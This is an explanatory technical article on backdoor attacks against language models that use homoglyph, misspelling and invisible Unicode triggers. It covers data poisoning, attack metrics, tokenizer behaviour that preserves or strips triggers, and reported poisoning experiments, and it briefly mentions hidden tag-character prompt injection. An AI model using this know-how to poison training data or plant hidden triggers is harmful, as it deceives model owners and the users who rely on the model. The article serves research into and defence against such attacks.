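# Character-level, homoglyph and invisible Unicode triggers for language models

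## Character-level triggers and how a backdoor is measured

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger. On every other input the model works as its owner expects, so ordinary testing gives no sign of the problem. Many published triggers are words or whole sentences, which a careful reader can at least see. Character-level triggers are smaller. They change the spelling of a word, or they leave its appearance alone and change only the codes that a computer stores for it. One line from an imaginary film review, in four versions:

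- Clean: The acting saves a thin plot.
- Misspelled: The actnig saves a thin plot.
- With a look-alike letter: The аcting saves a thin plot. The first letter of "аcting" is the Cyrillic а, which most fonts draw exactly like the Latin a.
- With an invisible character: The acting saves a thin plot. Imagine a zero-width space, a character that normally takes up no room on the screen, between "act" and "ing".

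A person sees one odd sentence and three identical ones. A program that compares the stored text finds four different strings.

In *BadNL*, Chen, Salem and colleagues (2020) build character-level triggers by inserting, deleting or substituting up to three characters in a word. They also use invisible characters because people easily spot misspellings. In *Natural Backdoor Attacks on NLP Models*, Sun (2020) also swaps two letters and notes that an edit can produce another real word. Changing one letter turns "book" into "boom", and adding one turns it into "books", so a spell checker has no misspelling to flag.

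### Characters and their appearance

Computers store text as numbers. Unicode, the standard that assigns these numbers, has room for 1,114,112 of them, called code points and written in hexadecimal after "U+". Latin a is U+0061 and Cyrillic а is U+0430. The shape on the screen is a glyph, and the Unicode Consortium's *Glossary of Unicode Terms* defines a font as a collection of glyphs for displaying character data. Unicode identifies a character by its code point, while the character's appearance depends on the font and the software displaying it. Language models read text through a tokenizer, a program that cuts the stored characters into numbered pieces without using the glyphs.

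Unicode contains look-alike characters by design. The *General Structure* chapter of the Unicode Standard explains that Unicode avoids duplicates within a script, so French, German and English share one letter Y. But it encodes the Latin, Cyrillic and Greek o separately, although most fonts show little or no difference, because they belong to different scripts and many older encodings already distinguished them. The Unicode Consortium never removes or reassigns a character once it has a code point, so the look-alikes are permanent.

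A homoglyph is a character that looks the same as another but has a different code point. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) notes that the Unicode Consortium publishes two lists of such characters, one of characters that fonts are meant to draw identically and another of characters that people commonly confuse by eye. A pair from the second list may be easy to tell apart in a different font. Some authors prefer the word homograph, which refers to whole strings that share a sequence of glyphs.

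An invisible character is a code point that normally displays nothing. Most have legitimate uses. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters*, the zero-width space (U+200B) marks possible word or line breaks in languages such as Thai and Khmer, which have no visible spaces between words, and the zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) stops neighbouring letters from connecting, as Persian spelling sometimes requires. The 65 control codes are inherited from older standards. A few, such as tab and line feed, visibly change the layout of a text, but the others usually have no visible effect. Tag characters were intended to label the language of a text within the text itself, a use the Consortium now discourages.

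The name "zero width" is slightly inaccurate, since software that spreads letters out to fill a line may add space on both sides of the character. When a program does not support a letter, the Unicode Consortium recommends showing a visible substitute such as an empty box. For unsupported zero-width joiners and similar characters, it recommends showing nothing. This helps an attacker because even outdated software tends to keep these characters hidden.

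### How training installs the backdoor

The attacker picks a trigger and an output, inserts the trigger into a small number of training examples, and replaces their correct answers with the chosen output. Trained on a mix of these and clean examples, the model learns to produce that output when the trigger appears. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a simple example. A small model is trained to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even when the user suggests a wrong city. In a fraction of the training examples, a short phrase precedes the question and the answer agrees with the user. The trained model corrects users unless the phrase appears, in which case it endorses whatever they suggested.

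Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models*, write the training objective as a sum of two parts. In plain notation:

total loss = Σ over clean examples of ℓ(M(x), y) + Σ over triggered examples of ℓ(M(x with trigger), t)

Here M is the model, x an input, y its correct answer, t the attacker's answer, and ℓ a penalty that grows as the model's output departs from the answer in the training data. For classifiers, ℓ is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives that answer. It is about 0.01 when the probability is 99% and about 4.6 when it is 1%.

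This sum is lowest for a backdoored model, as an example with invented numbers shows. Of 10,000 film reviews, half are positive and half are negative. An attacker adds a trigger to 300 of the negative ones and relabels them positive. A model that classifies every review by its sentiment has almost no loss on the clean reviews but a loss of 4.6 on each poisoned one, for a total of about 1,480. A model that labels every review positive has low loss on the poisoned reviews but high loss on the 4,700 remaining negative ones, for a total near 21,700. A model that classifies reviews by sentiment except when the trigger is present has a total of about 100. Training lowers the total, so it favours this backdoored model.

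An attacker who only supplies data doesn't need to implement this formula. Ordinary training already sums the loss over all examples, so poisoning some of them adds the second sum. An attacker who trains the model can also weight the two sums differently.

Attackers commonly change the answer in the examples they poison, but this leaves evidence in the data, such as a scathing review with a positive label. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) distinguishes this "dirty-label" poisoning from "clean-label" poisoning, which keeps the correct label. A clean-label attacker puts the trigger only into examples that already have the desired label, and the model learns to associate the trigger with that label.

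Chen and colleagues want a trigger to be easy for the model to pick up, nearly absent from clean text, and unremarkable to a human inspector. These aims conflict for word triggers because a rare word is also conspicuous. An altered code point largely avoids this conflict because it is rare in the stored text but looks ordinary on the screen. How much of that rarity is preserved in the model's input depends on the tokenizer. Some tokenizers replace an altered word with a placeholder for unknown text, while byte-level tokenizers keep every character distinct.

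### Four measures

The poison rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. In the example above, it is 300 out of 10,000, or 3%. *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems* (2019) describes an early experiment with whole sentences as triggers, which poisoned 50 to 500 reviews, or 0.5% to 5% of the training data. *A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing* (2022) treats a low rate as part of an attack's stealth, because an inspector is less likely to find an altered example when there are fewer of them. The rate is hard to interpret without the size of the dataset, since 3% of a billion documents is 30 million.

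The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. If 300 negative test reviews receive the trigger and the model calls 285 of them positive, the rate is 95%. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) counts only items whose true label differs from the attacker's target label. Adding 300 positive reviews that the model would have called positive anyway would raise the same backdoor's rate to 585 out of 600, or 97.5%.

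A high success rate can also have causes other than the backdoor. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, studied triggers made from writing style and sentence structure and concluded that the trigger was not the main reason for the attacks' very high success rates. They propose subtracting the success rate on a clean model from the rate on the poisoned one. If a clean model classifies 30 of the 300 triggered reviews as positive, the backdoor accounts for 85 of the 95 percentage points. The correction matters for character edits too, because a misspelling or an unusual code point can cause errors in a clean model.

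Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered test inputs that the model answers correctly. Suppose a clean model gets 920 of 1,000 reviews right and a backdoored one gets 915. The backdoored model's clean accuracy is 91.5%, half a percentage point below the clean model's, and few owners would notice the difference. Khilar's models stay at about 88%. In their formal definition, Chen and colleagues use the share of clean inputs on which the poisoned model agrees with a clean reference model. This test is stricter because two models can have the same accuracy and still err on different inputs.

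Both measures need adapting when the output is free text. Li and colleagues measure normal performance in translation by BLEU, a score for overlap with a reference translation, and in question answering by the share of exact matches. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) counts an attack as successful when the output meets a condition defined by the attacker. A model can repeat a fixed phrase more easily than it can write a plausible false answer, so a 95% success rate under one condition may reflect a far weaker attack than the same rate under another.

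False activation occurs when an input sets off the backdoor although nobody deliberately placed the trigger in it. The false activation rate is the share of ordinary inputs that do this. Many experiments do not report it, but *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) does for triggers made of ordinary words, using 5,000 general-purpose queries and three models. The rate was 0.8% to 1.2% for one-word triggers, 0.2% to 0.3% for two-word triggers, and 0.1% for five-word triggers. Even at 0.1%, a service with a million daily queries would have a thousand false activations a day, enough for users to complain. For a character-level trigger, the rate depends on how often people make that particular typing error or paste that character from elsewhere.

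### Triggers, perturbations and hidden instructions

The same characters can be used in attacks that involve no backdoor. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) tested unpoisoned models, including commercial systems from Microsoft and Google. A single invisible character, homoglyph, reordering or deletion could markedly reduce a vulnerable model's performance, and three were enough to break most of the models. *Fall of Giants* (2021) describes a similar attack with 24 zero-width characters. Chen and colleagues also use 24 zero-width characters, but put them in the training data.

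An edit that misleads an unpoisoned model is a perturbation. It exploits a weakness the model already has, whereas a trigger works because of earlier poisoning and, as Sun stresses, affects only the poisoned model. Vassilev, in a presentation for the US standards institute NIST, similarly divides attacks into those at training time and those at inference time, when the finished model is in use. NIST's taxonomy (2025) also separates data poisoning from evasion, its term for misleading a finished model.

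Invisible characters can also carry hidden instructions. Tag characters include an invisible counterpart for each basic Latin letter, so a person can write a whole sentence that a reader does not see. A model that can decode the characters may follow the instructions in that sentence. This is a form of prompt injection, the insertion of unwanted commands into a model's input. It requires neither poisoning the model nor causing it to misread the text.

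Comparing the model with a clean one of the same type usually separates the cases. If the effect disappears in the clean model, the pattern was a trigger. If it persists, changing the hidden text helps to distinguish a hidden instruction from a perturbation, because the output follows the wording of an instruction and a perturbation has no wording to change. Outsiders can seldom make this comparison for a commercial system because they have no clean copy of it.

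### Who could poison the data

The attacker with the least access is a contributor to a website. Li and colleagues assume an attacker who plants altered text on pages that developers later collect, controls less than 3% of the training data, and knows nothing about the model's design. They cite earlier work on planting disinformation in Wikipedia, a frequent source of training text. According to Vassilev's slides, about 0.001% of the data, or one example in 100,000, can cause failures, though "failures" includes more than backdoors. The website contributor's altered characters must also survive every cleaning step between the web page and the tokenizer.

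A dataset supplier has more control. In Chen and colleagues' setup, the attacker builds the entire training set and decides how many examples to poison. Someone else chooses the model and trains it, and the buyer's own data cleaning is the only defence.

A publisher of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, also controls the training. Sun describes an adversary who passes a poisoned model to a victim. According to the 2022 survey, victims accept such models because many users lack the resources to train their own, so they download a public model or hire an outside platform. Cleaning the training data doesn't help these users, because the training is over. They can still clean the inputs, since in all three situations the trigger has to reach the finished model, whether the attacker types it or an unsuspecting user copies it.

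### What each kind of evidence can establish

Tokenizer code and the Unicode standards show what happens to a given character before it reaches a model, but not whether the model will learn anything from it. Poisoning experiments can show this for the model, task and poison rate that the researchers chose. Large training runs on generative models test whether such results hold at a scale closer to commercial practice. There are few of these runs because they are expensive, and results from those that use a word or phrase as the trigger apply to characters only by inference.

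Studies of readers measure how often people notice altered text, though the test conditions may make them more watchful than usual. Published corpus pipelines show which characters a developer's filters delete or replace, and therefore which triggers could have got through. For unpublished pipelines, we can only guess. Tests of defences measure the share of attacks that a particular cleaning step stops, but only for the characters tested. Observing deployed systems can prove that invisible and look-alike characters reach models in ordinary use. To attribute a model's response to a backdoor, an observer would also need access to the training data or a clean model for comparison.

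## What tokenizers do to an altered character

Hugging Face's guide *Tokenization in Transformers v5* (2025) describes the steps that turn text into input for a language model. First, a normalizer rewrites the text, for example by lowercasing it, though this step is optional according to Hugging Face's *Tokenizers documentation*. A pre-tokenizer then cuts the text into rough chunks, often words. Finally, a splitting algorithm divides the chunks into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each token with its number.

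An altered character can disappear during normalization or splitting. The normalizer may delete it or turn it back into the ordinary letter. A poisoned example then reaches the model as clean text with a wrong answer, and the model learns nothing about the trigger. The splitting algorithm may also replace the whole word with the unknown token, [UNK], which doesn't identify the character that caused the replacement. Otherwise, the character reaches the model as one or more tokens. You can determine which case applies from the tokenizer's code, without training a model.

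The imaginary film review in the previous section contained three altered versions of the word "acting". One began with a Cyrillic а, one had a zero-width space in the middle, and one was misspelled as "actnig". Four common tokenizer designs treat these versions differently.

### A vocabulary of whole words

The simplest design is a list of words. The developer counts the words in a large text, gives each frequent word a number, and assigns everything else to [UNK]. In *TokSuite*, a comparison of 14 tokenizers, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) point out that a word or symbol missing from the tokenizer's training text will also be missing from its vocabulary. Hardly any text contains "acting" with a Cyrillic а, so that version becomes [UNK]. The misspelling and the version with the zero-width space normally do too, and in all three cases the model receives "The [UNK] saves a thin plot."

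The model's input still shows where the odd word was but not what made it odd, so a rare surname in the same position would produce the same input. The input also no longer contains the word "acting", which may have helped the model classify the review.

Some misspellings are common enough to have their own token. Altıntaş and colleagues give the example of "teh", which is more likely to have one if the tokenizer's developer used web pages rather than carefully edited text. An attacker who chooses a common typing error may therefore get a distinct token even from a word list, but ordinary users will also type it.

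### BERT's cleaning step and word pieces

The tokenizer of BERT, a 2018 Google language model, deletes some characters before splitting text into words and parts of words. In the code that Google Research (2024) copied from BERT, a cleaning function removes the null character, the replacement character U+FFFD (a stand-in for text that a program could not decode), and nearly all characters in the Unicode categories Cc (control characters) and Cf (format characters).

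Category Cc contains the control codes, and Cf contains format characters, including the zero-width space, the zero-width joiner and non-joiner, the tag characters, and the marks that control writing direction. The function makes an exception for tabs, line feeds and carriage returns, which it turns into ordinary spaces. It also turns characters in category Zs, such as the no-break space, into ordinary spaces.

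BERT's cleaning step removes the zero-width space from "acting" before splitting begins, so BERT receives the clean word. Poisoning BERT's training data with this character therefore only adds wrong labels. An invisible trigger can work on BERT only if its character belongs to another Unicode category or the developer skipped the cleaning step.

Some invisible characters belong to other categories. Variation selectors, which choose between forms of the preceding character, are in category Mn, the nonspacing marks. BERT's lowercase models delete these too, because the code strips accents by separating each letter from its marks and then dropping everything in Mn. This also turns "á" into "a", so an accented look-alike doesn't work as a trigger in these models. BERT's case-sensitive models skip the accent step, so a variation selector stays in the word.

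Other versions of the code delete slightly different sets of characters. Hugging Face's Rust version, published in Docs.rs' *tokenizers 0.22.2*, also removes private-use characters, to which Unicode gives no fixed meaning, and code points that Unicode has not assigned. A company that trains a model with Google's version, which keeps private-use characters, and runs it with Hugging Face's could therefore remove a working trigger without noticing.

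After cleaning, BERT's splitting algorithm, WordPiece, finds the longest piece in its vocabulary that matches the start of the word. It cuts that piece off and repeats the search on the rest, marking every later piece with "##". In the code's example, "unaffable" becomes "un", "##aff" and "##able". If at some point no piece matches, not even a single character, the algorithm discards the pieces it has found and returns [UNK] for the whole word. Hugging Face's Python version follows the same rule.

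If the tokenizer's vocabulary has an entry for the Cyrillic а, "аcting" becomes "а" followed by pieces that spell "cting"; otherwise the whole word becomes [UNK]. The vocabulary lists word beginnings and later pieces separately, so a tokenizer may be able to represent a letter at the start of a word but not in the middle.

English BERT's vocabulary includes some foreign characters. Its programmers explain in a code comment that the Chinese characters come from Chinese words in English Wikipedia. Cyrillic letters could have entered the same way. Li and colleagues write that the replaced characters in their look-alike attack become [UNK] and that training links this token to the attacker's output. This explanation holds only for characters outside the vocabulary. A look-alike in the vocabulary produces a few unusual pieces instead, so the backdoor would depend on those pieces.

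"Actnig" is different because all its letters are in the vocabulary. WordPiece splits it into short pieces that are common on their own but rarely occur in that order. Altıntaş and colleagues show this with the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" (day count). When a typist puts the space one letter too late, the multilingual version of BERT splits the phrase into "gün", "##s", "ay" and "##ısı", and the word for "count" is no longer recognizable in the pieces.

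A word made of ordinary characters can also become [UNK] if it is too long. Google's code returns the unknown token for words of more than 200 characters, and Hugging Face's Python code does so above 100. Hugging Face's code therefore turns a 150-letter string, such as a pasted fragment of encoded data, into [UNK], while Google's splits it into pieces.

### SentencePiece and its stored rules

SentencePiece is Google's library for building tokenizers. According to its *Use custom normalization rule*, the default normalization is NFKC, one of the four standard Unicode normalization forms, with extra rules for spaces. A developer can also choose plain NFKC, add a rule that mostly lowercases the text, or select "identity", which changes nothing.

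NFKC turns many styled letters, such as the wide "ａ" of East Asian typesetting, into ordinary ones, but it leaves the Cyrillic "а" unchanged because it is a separate letter. "Аcting" therefore passes through the default normalizer with its trigger intact. If the vocabulary has no entry for a character, the tokenizer may then return an unknown token. The tokenizer of Google's T5 cannot represent curly braces, which Altıntaş and colleagues say makes the model poorly suited to many programming languages.

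A developer can avoid unknown tokens with byte fallback, which reserves 256 vocabulary entries, one for each possible byte value. The tokenizer then encodes any character missing from its vocabulary as bytes. Google's open Gemma 3 models use byte fallback, according to Hugging Face's description. A SentencePiece tokenizer with byte fallback can therefore preserve an unfamiliar look-alike much as a byte-level tokenizer does.

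What happens to the zero-width space depends on the extra rules in SentencePiece's default normalizer. Unity's *Class NmtNormalizer* documents a similar normalizer for machine translation, which filters out control characters and turns various special characters into ordinary spaces. If the zero-width space is among them, the model receives "act ing", with a visible space, and anyone who hits the space bar by accident can produce the same input.

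SentencePiece changes characters using a table of replacements, and developers can write their own. An entry with an empty replacement deletes the character. SentencePiece stores the table in the tokenizer's model file, so the same rules apply during training and use. Someone who publishes a poisoned model usually supplies its tokenizer too, and can choose rules that preserve the trigger.

Altıntaş and colleagues measured what NFKC does for models that nobody had poisoned. They trained 14 models with about a billion parameters each, identical except for the tokenizer, and asked them simple multiple-choice questions in clean and altered form. Their measure is the relative drop in accuracy:

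drop = (accuracy on clean questions − accuracy on altered questions) / accuracy on clean questions

Accuracy fell by an average of about 53% when the questions contained styled Unicode characters. A drop of that size would take a model from 38 correct answers out of 40 to 18. The drop was 11% for XGLM, a multilingual model whose tokenizer applies NFKC normalization, but this normalization also prevents the tokenizer from representing or producing the styled characters.

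XGLM's advantage nearly disappeared on English questions with "noise", a category that mixes look-alike letters with typing, spacing and scanning errors. Its drop was 12%, against an average drop of 15%. This fits with NFKC leaving most look-alikes unchanged, but the result is weak evidence about any one kind of alteration because the category mixes several.

### Byte-level tokenizers

A byte-level tokenizer starts from the bytes of the text. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode, a character takes between one and four bytes. These are the bytes for the characters in the example, in hexadecimal:

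| Character | Code point | UTF-8 bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Latin a | U+0061 | 61 |
| Cyrillic а | U+0430 | D0 B0 |
| Zero-width space | U+200B | E2 80 8B |

A fixed rule converts code points to bytes. A two-byte character has the form 110xxxxx 10xxxxxx, where the x's hold the binary digits of the code point. In binary, 0430 is 10000110000, so its bytes are 11010000 10110000, or D0 B0. Three-byte characters have the form 1110xxxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx, so 200B becomes E2 80 8B.

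A byte has only 256 possible values, so the tokenizer can include all of them in its vocabulary and never needs [UNK]. Hugging Face's *tokenization qwen2*, the code for Alibaba's Qwen2 models, assigns a printable symbol to each byte. In Hugging Face's *Normalizers*, for example, a line feed appears as "Ċ". The program can turn these symbols back into the original bytes.

Most byte-level tokenizers then combine bytes into longer tokens by byte-pair encoding (BPE). To build the vocabulary, a program repeatedly finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens and adds their combination as a new token, until the vocabulary is full. The tokenizer applies these combinations to new text in the same order. A frequent word such as "have" ends up as one token. The two bytes of a frequent foreign letter, such as the Cyrillic а, may also become one token.

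Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, give a worked example. They replace letters with look-alikes to mark documents, so that the owner can later test whether someone trained a model on them. To illustrate the method, they list the tokens that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, receives for several versions of "I have a dream". These are the three versions of "have":

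| Letters replaced | GPT-2's tokens |
|---|---|
| None | 423 |
| a | 289, 16142, 303 |
| a and e | 289, 16142, 85, 16843 |

Token 289 is a space followed by "h", because GPT-2 attaches the space before a word to the word. Token 16142 is the Cyrillic а, which also replaces the "a" in their altered version of "dream". Token 303 is "ve". In the last row the "e" is a look-alike too, so GPT-2 uses separate tokens for the Latin "v" and the Cyrillic е, and the word that was originally one token is now four.

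A Cyrillic letter that begins a word can have different tokens from the same letter in the middle of one, as the article "a" in the same sentence shows. The article is normally token 257, a space plus "a". With the Cyrillic а it becomes 12466 and 108, although the same letter was the single token 16142 inside "have". Token 108 is the byte B0, the second half of the Cyrillic а, so 12466 must be a space plus the first half, D0. GPT-2 applies its combinations in order of token number, lowest first, so the space joins the first byte before the two halves of the letter can join each other.

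The zero-width space shares its first two bytes, E2 80, with the curly apostrophe (E2 80 99) and the long dash (E2 80 94). If the vocabulary has a token for this common pair but none for the whole character, only the final byte distinguishes the trigger from everyday punctuation. A zero-width space usually also splits the word it is inserted into. *TokDrift* (2025), a study of tokenizers for programming code, reports that most open models group neighbouring letters into chunks before they apply BPE. A Cyrillic а stays in its chunk because it is a letter, but a zero-width space can break "acting" into "act", the invisible character, and "ing".

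A few models use bytes without combining them into larger tokens. ByT5, a Google model with a vocabulary of only 259 tokens, receives "acting" as six bytes. With the Cyrillic а it receives seven, and the last five are unchanged. Under BPE, changing one letter can also change how the tokenizer groups its neighbours, as it did with "ve". Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that ByT5 coped well with spelling errors in their tests because its tokenization is more predictable. In one test with zero-width characters its accuracy rose by 11%, though with about 40 questions per language that is only a few answers. Predictable bytes give an attacker a consistent trigger, but they also make that trigger less disruptive to an unpoisoned model.

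Larger models still seem to be affected by such changes. Altıntaş and colleagues trained models with the Llama 3.2 tokenizer at 300 million, one billion and seven billion parameters, and found average drops of 26%, 26% and 22%. Much larger models from industry also showed only modest improvements.

### Why a rare pattern is easy to learn

A model can learn any consistent pattern in its training data, including a common word, but clean examples may contradict it. In the previous section's invented dataset, an attacker adds a trigger to 300 of 5,000 negative film reviews and relabels them as positive. Suppose that C of the remaining 4,700 negative reviews contain the same pattern by chance. If the model has no other way to tell the two groups apart, training moves its predicted probability of "positive" for a negative review with the pattern towards

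p = 300 / (300 + C)

If the trigger is a word that appears in half of the remaining reviews, C is 2,350 and p is about 11%, so the model classifies the review as negative and the attack fails. If only two clean reviews contain the pattern, p is above 99%. A token sequence such as 289, 16142, 303 rarely occurs in clean English text, so C is close to zero.

A token that the model has rarely encountered may give the attacker a further advantage. Each token number selects one row in a large table, the embedding table, and that row of numbers represents the token inside the model. During training, the input side of the model adjusts a row only when its token occurs in the text:

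adjustment to a token's row ∝ −Σ over its occurrences of (change in loss per change in the row)

If a token never occurs in the training text, the model never looks up its row in the embedding table, so the row stays near its random starting values, apart from general adjustments that some training methods make to every row. If the token then appears only in poisoned examples, those examples alone determine how its row changes, and training can shape it to serve the backdoor with little effect on other text. A common word's row is harder to repurpose, because every clean sentence containing the word pulls the row back towards its ordinary use. In models that use one table both to read and to predict tokens, even absent tokens receive some adjustment, mostly in a direction that makes the model less likely to produce them.

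Some tokens in a model's vocabulary rarely or never appear in the text on which the model trains. This happens because developers usually build the tokenizer separately, on a smaller dataset than the model's, and a string can be frequent enough there to get its own token but rare in the model's training data. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) presents automatic methods for finding these tokens in open models. It calls them "under-trained" and reserves "untrained" for cases with clear evidence that the token never occurred in the training data. These tokens are popularly called "glitch tokens" because they can cause false statements or garbled output when they appear in an input. They may also help users get around a model's safety restrictions.

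Later researchers have looked for faster ways to find these tokens and for ways to repair them. *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes leaving the finished model unchanged and splitting the affected text into different tokens. This might also disable a backdoor tied to one under-trained token, because the model would no longer receive that token. But these researchers study tokens left under-trained by accident, and their work does not show that such tokens make better triggers.

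The idea also does not apply to every altered character. In the GPT-2 example, the tokens for "h", "v" and "ve" are common, and the token for the Cyrillic а appears wherever GPT-2's training data included Russian. Only the mix of Latin and Cyrillic letters within a word is rare. The model has to recognize a combination of tokens, and changing one row of the table cannot teach it to do that. Misspellings such as "actnig" are similar. For these triggers, the lack of contradicting examples probably matters more than any lack of earlier training.

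The language of the training data affects what the model has to learn to recognize the trigger. In a set of English film reviews, the Cyrillic а may occur only in the trigger, so token 16142 alone is enough to identify a poisoned review. In a dataset with many Russian reviews, the token appears thousands of times under both labels, so the model has to learn the combination of Cyrillic and Latin letters instead.

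### The unknown token compared with a byte sequence

Many different inputs can accidentally trigger a backdoor that responds to [UNK]. With a word-level vocabulary, any unfamiliar name or typing error can produce the token. With BERT's vocabulary, a single unsupported symbol in a word is enough, and with T5's, a few lines of pasted program code could produce it.

Unknown tokens are also more likely than rare patterns to occur in the clean training data. If 200 of the 4,700 clean negative reviews contain [UNK], the formula gives p = 300 / 500, or 60%, compared with more than 99% for a pattern that occurs in only two of them, so the attacker needs more poisoned examples than with a rare pattern. Relabelling the poisoned examples also removes evidence of the trigger's ordinary meaning, which leaves the clean reviews containing [UNK] as the main obstacle.

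Attackers can make the trigger more specific by using several unknown tokens in a fixed arrangement. Li and colleagues replace a fixed number of characters at chosen positions in the text. The model can then learn to respond to, say, three unknown tokens at the beginning of a sentence and ignore a single one further on. How often this pattern appears by accident depends on the text users submit.

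The attacker also benefits from [UNK] covering many different characters. Any unsupported character in the right position triggers the backdoor, so deleting one look-alike does not disable it. The attacker can also use one character in the poisoned data and another in the later attack.

A byte-level tokenizer gives the attacker more choice. Replacing the "a" in "have" with a Cyrillic а, the "e" with a Cyrillic е, or both produces three words that look the same but have different token sequences. An attacker could use only one of them as the trigger. Wei and colleagues use 28 look-alike substitutions for Latin letters and report that an average word contains 2.5 replaceable letters, so even a short sentence has many versions that look identical.

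A byte-level tokenizer makes a precise trigger possible, but the model may still learn a broader rule than the attacker intended. If every poisoned example contains "have" with a Cyrillic а and no clean example contains a Cyrillic letter, the model could fit the training data equally well by responding to this exact word, to any word that mixes scripts, or to any Cyrillic letter. If it learned the last rule, every Russian sentence would activate the backdoor. To prevent this, the attacker can add training examples with similar alterations and correct answers.

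### Normalizer settings in open models

For current models, the relevant settings are those that would remove a look-alike or invisible character before the tokenizer splits the text. Hugging Face documents them for Meta's Llama family and for one Gemma model. Tests by Altıntaş and colleagues provide indirect evidence for other models, because a tokenizer that applied NFKC should resemble XGLM, which dropped only 11% on styled text.

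| Model family | Normalizer | Source and date | Drop on styled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None in the Llama tokenizer class | Hugging Face, December 2025 | 59% (Llama 3.2) |
| Gemma | A text replacement rule (Gemma 3 270M) | Hugging Face, December 2025 | 57% (Gemma 2) |
| Qwen | NFKC unlikely | Inferred from Altıntaş and colleagues, December 2025 | 57% (Qwen 3) |
| Mistral | NFKC unlikely | Inferred from Altıntaş and colleagues, December 2025 | 54% (Tekken tokenizer) |
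| DeepSeek | Unconfirmed | *TokDrift*, October 2025, covers splitting only | Not tested |

Gemma's replacement rule most likely turns spaces into a marker character, since its decoder contains a matching rule that reverses the change. It would not affect letters. *TokDrift* reports that DeepSeek-V3 divides text into chunks in much the same way as Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Their normalizers may still differ, because a developer can choose the normalizer and the chunking method independently.

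The results for Qwen and Mistral do not rule out NFC, a milder form of normalization. The Unicode Consortium defines NFC as separating characters into their standard components and then recombining them, so an "e" followed by a separate accent becomes the single character "é". This would break a trigger that depends on whether an accent is stored as a separate character, but the Cyrillic а and the zero-width space would still reach the splitting algorithm unchanged.

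These settings apply to the versions in the table, and developers can change them in a later release. A company that offers a model online can also clean the text before it reaches the tokenizer, and the published tokenizer files would not show that.

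## Poisoning experiments with look-alike letters

Even if a look-alike letter survives the tokenizer, the model must still learn something from it. Li and colleagues tested this in 2021 by fine-tuning existing models (training them further) on partly poisoned data. The models were a toxic-comment filter, a translation system and a question-answering system.

Their substitutes came from the confusables table, the Unicode Consortium's list of commonly confused characters. Some of these substitutes are much easier to spot than others. For the letter "e", the table includes the Cyrillic е, but also a blackletter e and the estimated sign ℮ from food packaging.

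### The toxic-comment filter

The comments came from a public competition on Kaggle. Of 159,571 comments, 16,225 were toxic. Li and colleagues combined these with an equal number of harmless ones to make a balanced set of 32,450, and kept a tenth of it for testing. They fine-tuned BERT on the remaining 29,205 comments for three epochs, or passes through the data.

To poison a comment, they took a toxic one, replaced between one and five neighbouring characters with look-alikes, and labelled it non-toxic. The replaced characters were at the front, in the middle or at the rear of the comment. At a poison rate of 3%, or 876 comments, the attack success rates were as follows:

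| Characters replaced | Front | Middle | Rear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.70% | 68.64% | 85.59% |
| 2 | 94.95% | 94.40% | 92.36% |
| 3 | 98.65% | 96.43% | 94.03% |
| 4 | 99.45% | 97.72% | 95.26% |
| 5 | 99.45% | 96.92% | 95.81% |

Li and colleagues see no significant difference between the three positions. With a single character, though, the result for the middle position is 15 percentage points lower than for the front.

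The poisoning barely changed the filter's normal performance. Li and colleagues measure this by the AUC, the probability that the filter scores a random toxic comment as more toxic than a random harmless one. The AUC was 94.80% for the clean model and between 94.21% and 95.32% for the poisoned ones.

The attack also worked with far fewer than 876 examples. With three characters replaced at the front, 87 poisoned comments, or 0.3% of the training data, gave a success rate of 97.91%. Using ten times as many raised the rate by less than one percentage point. Altering the 87 comments took 600 milliseconds, and fine-tuning took 84 minutes on one graphics card.

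Longer triggers work better, probably because BERT's vocabulary includes some of the substitute characters. A single unsupported character turns a whole word into the unknown token, [UNK], so replacing more letters in that word helps only if some substitutes are supported. Suppose the vocabulary lacks 80% of them. Replacing one letter then produces [UNK] in 80% of comments, two letters in 1 − 0.2² = 96%, and three in 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%. These hypothetical rates are close to the measured success rates for triggers at the front. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation. Another possible reason is that a longer trigger can run into the next word and produce a second [UNK].

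More seriously, they don't report how an unpoisoned filter classifies the altered comments. In one of their illustrations, the trigger at the end of a comment falls on an insult, which the tokenizer turns into [UNK]. A filter without a backdoor might let that comment through too. Shen and colleagues recommend subtracting a clean model's success rate, but that is impossible here because the rate isn't reported. The correction would probably be small for triggers at the front, which leave most of the comment readable.

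Li and colleagues don't report a false activation rate either. The steady AUC suggests accidental activations were uncommon in their test data, because toxic comments that happened to contain the trigger would have received low toxicity scores and lowered the AUC. The rate could be different on a website whose users often write unsupported symbols.

### Translation and question answering

For translation, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a published English-to-French model for one pass over 40.8 million sentence pairs. In the poisoned pairs, they replaced the first few letters or digits of the English sentence with randomly chosen look-alikes. They also prefixed the correct translation with a French sentence saying that more information about the election was available "on our website". They counted an attack as successful if the output contained this sentence.

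With three replaced characters, the success rate on 1,000 test sentences was close to 100%, even at the lowest poison rate of 0.05%. Because the dataset is large, that rate still amounts to 20,421 sentence pairs. The poisoned models' BLEU scores averaged 0.32 points above the clean model's 44.03, so ordinary translations did not suffer.

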